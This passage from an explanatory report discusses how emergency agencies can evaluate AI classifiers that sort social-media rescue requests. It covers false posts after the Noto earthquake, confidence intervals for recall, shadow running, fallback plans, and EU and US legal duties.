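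Satellite images can show whether a building was still standing on a given day. After the floods in Nepal in August 2026, which also produced a wave of false claims, a satellite company published its images free of charge. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #12*, explains how to use them:

1. Note when the satellite took the image, which may be well before the company published it.
2. Check how much is visible. One recent image of the flooded area was 94% cloud.
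3. Find an earlier image of the same spot at the same scale.
4. Make sure that the earlier image is recent enough, or years of building work and seasonal changes in the river will look like flood damage.

This works well for mapping damage over several days, but it is little use to a crew that must decide within minutes. The Elm Street post has no picture to check, and there is nobody to phone. An operations centre could confirm that number 14 exists and that the street is flooded, and read the account's earlier posts for signs that the writer lives nearby. Even if everything fits, the post could be false, and the only way left to find out is to send a boat.

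How readily a coordinator should send crews to unconfirmed pleas depends on how common false pleas are. If one in ten is false, a crew that visits ten addresses will waste one trip, but ignoring all ten pleas would leave nine families without help. In Nanao, where nearly all the posts were apparently false, visiting every address would have wasted almost every trip unless someone had first grouped the copied posts.

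### Can a program detect false posts?

The Japanese company Spectee, whose customers include Kumamoto's prefectural government, uses both programs and people to check posts. One program scores how suspicious a post looks, based on patterns in past disinformation. Others check whether the account is new, which makes it more suspicious, and compare pictures with a database of earlier disasters. A person makes the final decision. The personal website describing this system includes no figures for how often the programs are right, and a Spectee executive concedes that AI is not yet perfect.

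Matching against a database should work well for recycled footage, but newly generated pictures and invented text have no original to find. Torisawa argues that it is extremely difficult to tell LLM-written text from human-written text, and that deleting whatever looks artificial would also remove many human posts. According to Jiji Press' *1 Year On*, nine organisations, including Fujitsu, NEC and the University of Tokyo, set out to build a system by the end of March 2026 to collect and evaluate false information.

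Checking whether an address exists is quick and probably the most useful automatic test for rescue requests. It would have caught the eight posts about Suzu and the 2026 plea from the person supposedly buried alive. It would miss false requests that use a real address copied from a map, and it would wrongly flag people who need help but mistype their address.

A detector of false rescue requests would need to be very accurate before an agency could let it discard posts. Suppose 104 of 1,091 requests are false, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the genuine requests. It would flag 94 false requests and 99 genuine ones. Deleting every flagged post would mean ignoring 99 real requests to avoid 94 wasted checks. The flag could still help a person decide which requests to phone about before sending a crew.

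### Needs that nobody posts

Responders can check a false post, but people who lose their connection may leave no posts to check. After the Noto earthquake, power cuts and broken lines put mobile base stations out of action for long periods and cut off fixed internet connections. Power took about 30 days to restore, and emergency repairs to the communications network took about two weeks, according to Mitsubishi Research Institute's *令和６年能登半島地震におけるデジタル活用動向等に関する調査*. People in those areas could have been trapped with no way to say so online.

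Even people with a signal may not post. In the four municipalities at the tip of the peninsula, 48.7% of residents were 65 or older in the 2020 census (Mas, Nagata and colleagues, 2024, *社会的対応についての分析*). Older people are generally less likely to use X, and are also likely to need more help leaving a damaged house.

The numbers of posts from these municipalities are hard to interpret. D-SUMM extracted 581 rescue reports naming Wajima or Suzu, or about 15 for every 1,000 residents. The other two municipalities, Noto town and Anamizu, had at most 182 between them, or about 8 per 1,000. A map of the posts would not show whether these two towns suffered less damage, lost their signal for longer or had fewer X users, or whether copied posts inflated the numbers for Wajima and Suzu.

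Better sorting, whether by people or programs, can't correct for unequal posting. Suppose 50 families need rescue in each of two villages, but ten families post in the first village and only one posts in the second. A perfect filter would find ten requests from the first village and one from the second. A filter that finds 70% of requests would find seven from the first and one or none from the second. Either way, the first village would seem to need far more boats, although the need is equal.

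To adjust the counts, an agency would need to know what share of people in each village posts, which it can't know on the night of a flood. No adjustment helps where hardly anyone posts, as in the 2013 Pakistan test. An agency can't detect the missing reports from measured recall either, because recall is calculated only from the posts that a team collected.

A lack of posts from a place where people normally post could be a reason to send someone, but an agency needs other sources to interpret it. Maps of failed base stations show where people can't post, and emergency calls or aerial photographs can cover some of the gaps. NICT also helped to develop SOCDA, a chatbot that asks registered people, such as members of volunteer fire corps, what damage they can see. By December 2023, 120 Japanese municipalities were using a commercial service based on it. False reports should be rarer because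 SOCDA questions people the authorities already trust, but it can't reach anyone without a signal.

People had to go to Noto's cut-off settlements to find out who needed what. Municipal staff, many of them disaster victims themselves, gathered information about shelters, as did the Self-Defence Forces and medical teams. The prefecture combined this information on a platform that began operating on 14 January, nearly two weeks after the earthquake, according to MIC's 2024 white paper, *令和6年版 情報通信白書*.

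## What evidence should an emergency agency require before relying on a system?

The more work an agency leaves to a system, the more evidence it needs that the system's errors are rare. It can gather most of this evidence itself, starting with inexpensive tests on stored posts and ending with records from live events.

### What an error costs in each use

| Use | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed post | Evidence to require |
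|---|---|---|---|
| Background awareness, such as a map of flooded roads | Small, if analysts look for several posts that agree | Small, unless a whole district is missing | Tests on past disasters, and a comparison with other sources |
| Alerts to an analyst | 20 seconds of reading, or a ten-minute phone call | Possibly a life | All the tests below |
| Direct dispatch of a crew | A wasted trip while others wait | Possibly a life | More than any published test provides |

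Agencies should not let a classifier send crews directly. With a loose threshold, most trips would be wasted, and even a perfect classifier would have sent a crew to the false address in Wajima.

For alerts, an agency that wants to replace human readers with a classifier needs much stronger evidence than one that adds a classifier to a stream nobody reads. An agency that sends its volunteers home loses any request for help that they would have found and the classifier misses. If nobody read the posts before, a family whose request the classifier misses is no worse off than it would have been without the system.

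An agency needs the least evidence for a system it uses for background awareness, but many small errors can still mislead it if they are all in the same direction. For example, a classifier that works poorly in a minority language could make a flooded district where people speak that language look quiet.

### Tests on past disasters

The easiest evidence to gather comes from running the system on stored posts from events that were not used to develop it. The events should match the agency's hazards, languages and platforms. The agency should ask for precision and recall on urgent posts for each event separately, because averages hide poor performance on individual events, as the uneven scores in the Incident Streams contest showed.

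Published results are not enough evidence on their own, partly because most of them come from Twitter. Only around 5% of the studies that Gopal and colleagues reviewed also discussed other platforms. The true share is probably higher, because the reviewers used "Twitter" as their only search term for social media, but a fire service whose residents use Facebook will still find little to rely on. Emergency staff interviewed by Purohit and colleagues mentioned WeChat, WhatsApp and Nextdoor as sources of important information that is difficult to collect. One of them, who works in meteorology, found videos useful because they show how deep the water is and whether it is entering houses, so a test on text alone would be of little use to that person.

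The agency should keep the test posts away from the supplier until the supplier has finished adjusting the system. Jiang and Radenkovic did this by comparing 28 combinations of settings on a separate set of posts and opening the test set only after fixing their choice. Suppose a supplier tried 28 versions on the agency's test, each with a true recall of 80%, and reported the best. If the test contained 20 urgent posts and the versions erred independently, there would be an 87% chance that at least one found 19 or 20 of them. Real versions make similar errors, so the reported recall would be less exaggerated, but the agency couldn't tell by how much.

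Agencies also need to store posts during every flood, since people delete their requests for help afterwards. These posts contain names and home addresses, so someone has to decide who may see them. Jiang and Radenkovic treated the text of individual posts as restricted material even though it came from a public data set.

Good results on a few events do not rule out a high failure rate. A system that fails in 45% of floods would still succeed in five floods in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Five successes out of five are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten successes out of ten would lower that limit to 26%. Few agencies have stored posts from ten floods, so most would have to pool their posts with those of neighbouring agencies.

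### How many urgent posts the test needs

Most tests contain many posts but few urgent ones, and only the urgent posts count towards recall. Suppose a system finds 18 of 20 rescue requests. Its measured recall is 90%, but luck plays a large part with so few posts. A formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 gives a range of plausible values for the true recall:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

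Here p is the measured recall, n is the number of urgent posts in the test, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table shows the result for four tests with the same measured recall.

| Urgent posts found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% |

An agency that sees a claim of "90% recall" should ask how many urgent posts were in the test. If there were only 20, the system might miss three urgent posts in ten in actual use. About 100 seems a sensible minimum, since increasing the number to 400 narrows the confidence interval by only a few percentage points on each side.

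Finding 100 rescue requests is the hard part. The cost estimate for a two-day flood included 50 hours to label 2,000 posts. At the base rate in the 50,000-post example, those 2,000 would contain about four rescue requests. A random sample would have to include all 50,000 posts to contain 100 requests, and one person would need 278 hours to read them once.

The agency can instead search the stored posts for street addresses and words such as "trapped", and add the requests it finds to a random sample of other posts. This makes the test practical but slightly too easy, because the added requests are all ones that a search could find. Searching for addresses as well as words helps, because it finds requests like the Elm Street post, which a search for "trapped" would miss.

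A test set enriched in this way also exaggerates precision, so the agency has to recalculate it for a real stream. Suppose the test has 100 requests and 900 other posts, and the system selects 90 of the requests and 18 of the others. Its precision in the test is 83%, but with the same 2% error rate on other posts, its precision in the 50,000-post stream is only 8%. Because the 2% is based on 18 errors in 900 posts, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%, so staff should expect between four and nine hours of reading a day.

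These intervals account only for chance in which posts ended up in the test, not for how different the next flood will be.

### Checking the posts the system discarded

A labelled test set cannot show what the system misses in a live stream, where nobody has labelled the posts. Suppose people confirm 90 rescue requests among the 1,088 posts that pass the loose threshold. The other 48,912 posts go unread, so the agency has to read a random sample of them to estimate how many requests they contain.

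If the sample contains no requests, the agency can use a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. Let p be the share of requests among the discarded posts. The chance of seeing none in a sample of n posts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of p that is still plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a check of 3,000 discarded posts finds no missed requests, the upper limit on the share of discarded posts that are requests is 1 in 1,000, or 49 posts. The system might then have found only 90 of 139 requests, a recall of 65%.

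| Posts read without finding a request | Reading time | Requests that could remain | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 hours | 293 | 23% |
| 3,000 | 17 hours | 49 | 65% |
| 6,500 | 36 hours | 23 | 80% |
| 14,700 | 82 hours | 10 | 90% |

The rule slightly overstates the reading needed for large samples, because reading a quarter of the posts leaves fewer unread. An exact calculation for the last row gives about 12,700 posts.

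Even a good system can easily fail this check. In the example, true recall is 90% and ten requests are among the discarded posts. A random sample of 6,500 would include at least one of them about three times in four. With exactly one miss in the sample, the upper limit rises from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the agency could claim only that recall was at least 72%. Reporting the whole range is therefore better than setting a pass mark that depends on a sample with no misses.

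The readers' own errors weaken the result further. If they recognise only 80% of the requests they see and find none in 3,000 posts, 61 requests could still be undiscovered, and recall could be as low as 60%. The agency can measure how many requests the readers miss by hiding known requests in the sample.

Neighbouring agencies that share a system can split the reading. If six agencies each read 1,100 discarded posts from the shared stream, together they would cover more than 6,500 posts in about six hours each. Some checks take less work, but none can replace the random sample.

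An agency can read the discarded posts that scored just below the threshold. Reading the top 1,000 takes five and a half hours. If they include six requests, recall is at most 94%. If they include none, the system seems to handle borderline posts well, but it may still have scored other requests far below the threshold. Posts whose top two scores are close are also worth reading, but Jiang and Radenkovic treat that gap only as a relative sign of ambiguity and don't recommend it as a confidence threshold for real use.

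Another option is to search all the collected posts for addresses in the emergency-call log. Suppose 40 addresses appear in both, and the system had selected the posts about 34 of them. Recall for those addresses is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 71% to 93%. This takes a few hours and uses requests that someone has already confirmed by phone. But it misses people who didn't get through to the emergency line, and they matter most to a social media team. In Wuppertal, where the volunteers kept only four posts asking for help, there would probably have been too few matches to estimate recall.

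### The agency's own readers on the same posts

A recall of 70% could be worse than the agency's current team achieves, or far better. To find out, the agency should have that team label the same posts without seeing the system's labels. Anyone who decided the correct labels should not take part.

Suppose the test contains 100 requests. The system finds 90 and the readers find 80, as follows.

| | Readers found it | Readers missed it |
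|---|---|---|
| System found it | 75 | 15 |
| System missed it | 5 | 5 |

Only the 20 requests on which the system and the readers differ help to decide which is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the system's lead is probably real. Together they found 95 requests. The five that only the readers found are worth studying, because they show which posts the agency should keep sending to readers.

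In one respect, this comparison overstates how well the readers would do on a real night, when requests are hours apart. If the test has 100 requests among 2,000 posts, a reader sees a request about every seven minutes and is less likely to forget the category.

A more realistic test gives the readers a day's stream and only the hours they would have in practice. Two people working 12-hour shifts can each read 2,160 posts, so together they cover 8.6% of the 50,000. If they recognise 95% of the requests they see, they find about eight of the 100. If they read only the posts that pass the loose threshold, they would each finish in three hours and together find about 85, provided they stayed just as alert. Without the filter, the team misses requests almost entirely because it never reaches those posts, and a test with unlimited reading time would hide this.

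### Shadow running during real events

The agency has to run the system during real events, without letting it affect decisions, because tests on stored posts cannot show whether the data feed keeps up, how long posts wait or how many alerts arrive overnight. It should record when each post went up and when the system collected it, classified it and showed it to an analyst. Staff should also log their working hours so the agency can compare costs.

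Averages are a poor summary of delays. If 36 of 40 requests reach the analyst in five minutes and four take three hours, the median delay is 5 minutes and the mean is 22.5 minutes. The agency could not tell from either figure that one request in ten took three hours. It should ask for the longest delays and the reason for each.

A trial in a quiet week will not reveal problems that appear only under load. A model that takes 1.6 seconds per post can handle 2,250 an hour, which is enough on most days. If 3,000 an hour arrive, the backlog grows by 750 an hour, and after six hours a new post waits two hours. The agency can test this without waiting for a flood by replaying stored posts at the rate they arrived on its busiest day, and then at twice that rate.

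During a shadow run, the system may find a plea for help that nobody else has seen. Staff can't ignore it to protect the experiment, so the agency should decide beforehand that someone will pass on such posts. It should also count each one, because they are the best evidence it will get that the system adds something.

Shadow running measures delays, false alarms and workload well, but it measures recall poorly because a single event may produce only a handful of rescue requests. It also can't show how people will behave once they depend on the alerts. For that, the agency needs a trial in which staff use the alerts in their work, like the ones in Dortmund and Hamburg.

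### Monitoring, fallback and a responsible person

The evidence goes out of date while the agency is using the system, because suppliers replace models, residents change platforms and new slang appears. The agency should rerun its test set after every change to the model or its instructions, and hide a few known requests for help in the live queue during each event to check that the system finds them.

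An agency can detect some faults by counting the posts the system passes each hour. If the system normally passes 66 of 3,000, chance alone would rarely take the count below about 40 or above about 90. Real streams vary more than chance alone would predict, so a count outside that range is only a reason to check whether the disaster or the system has changed.

The most dangerous failure is probably a feed that stops without anyone noticing. An empty list of rescue requests looks the same whether nobody needs help or the prepaid credit for X has run out. The screen should always show when the last post arrived, and the system should alert someone when posts stop arriving.

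The fallback can be as simple as a written list of search terms and places, people who know how to search each platform by hand, and a number for calling in a volunteer team. Staff need to practise it, because they will use it when other things have failed too. The results must also reach partner agencies in a form they can receive. Purohit and colleagues write that some US jurisdictions still rely on fax machines to report to one another.

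One named person on each shift should have the authority to change the threshold, switch the system off and call the supplier. This is a larger commitment than it appears, because many emergency staff already do several jobs and the agency may have to take other work away from that person.

### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, including logging, human oversight and a declared level of accuracy. Point 5(d) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, and systems that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or set priorities for dispatching them. A system that triages social media posts may also be covered, depending on what the agency uses it for.

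The Act does not define an emergency call. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) draw on EU telecoms law, which describes communication between a person and an emergency call centre with the aim of getting help. This can include text messages and video. A family's public post to its followers probably does not qualify, because the family did not send it to a call centre. A direct message to a fire service might qualify if the service accepts pleas for help that way.

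The part of the entry about dispatch can cover systems that detect emergencies without any calls, but the Commission explains that this applies only if a system's specific purpose is to decide when or where to send responders. It lists as outside the entry a system that processes social media feeds to detect a new trending topic, with no link to dispatch. Most systems used for background awareness should therefore also fall outside the entry.

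Ranking rescue requests for a boat coordinator seems close to two uses that the European Commission considers high-risk, even if the coordinator makes every decision. One, described on the Commission's *Essential Services* page, is a program that marks waiting emergency calls as life-threatening and leaves the decision to the call-taker. The other is a wildfire system that gives clear recommendations on where to send staff.

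An exemption covers systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The Commission applies it to a tool that interprets weather data before a likely flood, where analysts and a commander confirm the priorities. An agency could argue that a reading list for analysts is equally preparatory, but the program that marks waiting calls is a strong counterexample, because it too only helps a person to choose. The exemption also does not cover systems that profile individuals. A feature that rates how far to trust an account's owner based on the account's history might count as profiling, so an agency should get legal advice before buying a system that has one.

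The guidelines could still change. The draft is dated 19 May 2026 and its examples are not exhaustive, according to the European Commission's page *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission invited comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version afterwards, according to its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

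Agencies have time to prepare, because the duties for systems in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed the duties in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and slow preparations in member states, which made compliance harder than expected. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management.

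Systems already in use before the deadline get more leeway unless their design changes significantly. The newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for systems that public authorities use. An agency that buys a system in 2027 should still ask for evidence that would satisfy the Act, since it will eventually need it.

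Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the US Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies that use such systems must test them before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and make sure a person can step in. They must also give affected people a way to appeal. A system that decides which rescue request a federal crew answers would appear to meet this definition, but a map of flooded roads probably would not.

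The memorandum does not bind counties and cities, where most disaster response begins, but a county could copy the list into its contracts. The requirement to offer an appeal would need some thought, because a family stranded on a roof can't appeal against a ranking it never sees. The nearest equivalent to an appeal is a second route to help, such as the emergency number.

### What emergency managers need in order to trust a tool

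Purohit and colleagues asked practitioners what keeps them from using social media, not when they would trust a classifier, but the answers still show what a tool would have to provide. The main barriers were a lack of staff or management support and unverified information. A few respondents also named a lack of training. They were 40% of the 10% who chose "other", or about 4% of answers.

Interviewees complained mostly about checking and locating posts. One, who works with a state transport department, said that information from social media has to be confirmed before the department can display it. Another called geolocation one of the most difficult things to do with social media. Better sorting solves neither problem. A tool might win more trust if it showed next to each post whether the address exists, whether the account has posted since, and who has already phoned.

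The researchers also note that practitioners find existing detectors of misleading posts inadequate because they miss too many of these posts. These practitioners want higher recall, which a supplier could demonstrate only with the kind of numbers discussed above. The fire service staff in the German trials instead wanted to see what the filters had removed.

Human teams also had to earn the trust of sceptical agencies, which they did by being useful in one event after another. A member of one national volunteer organisation recalled that it began with no official agency behind it and had to rely on persistence and credibility. Shadow running lets agencies judge a program in the same way, and a log of what it found and missed in three real floods would probably persuade a duty officer more than a benchmark score would.

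Bruce Malamud, who co-wrote the review by Gopal and colleagues, said in AlphaGalileo's *How social media data and analytics are informing disaster management research* that social media "does not replace official data or professional judgement". He sees its value in adding information about local impacts and needs that other sources may miss.

### When the alternative is reading nothing

An agency that required all of these tests might never use a system, and for many agencies the alternative is that nobody reads the posts. If an agency compares a classifier with a perfect reader it does not have, it will reject tools that could help.

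Even a weak filter can help readers find many more rescue requests. In the Incident Streams contest, the Dublin entry selected 261 tweets, about two hours of reading, and these contained 34 rescue requests. A random sample of the same size would have contained half a request on average.

This argument holds only if the system takes no staff time from other work. Staff might otherwise spend the two hours of reading answering phones, and each plausible post leads to a ten-minute call. In Wuppertal, where people in trouble mostly phoned, an extra person on the emergency line could well have helped more than a classifier.

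If an agency announces that it monitors posts with AI, some residents may post instead of phoning. Suppose 50 families switch and the system finds 90% of their posts. Five families who would have reached a call-taker now reach nobody, but the agency's statistics would show 45 successful finds. Agencies that use such a system should keep telling people to phone first and to post only if they can't get through.

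An untested system can therefore be worth using for alerts if it only adds posts for a person to check, nobody closes another channel because of it, and the agency keeps the records it needs to test the system while using it. Using the same system to decide which pleas nobody will read would be reckless if people were reading them before.
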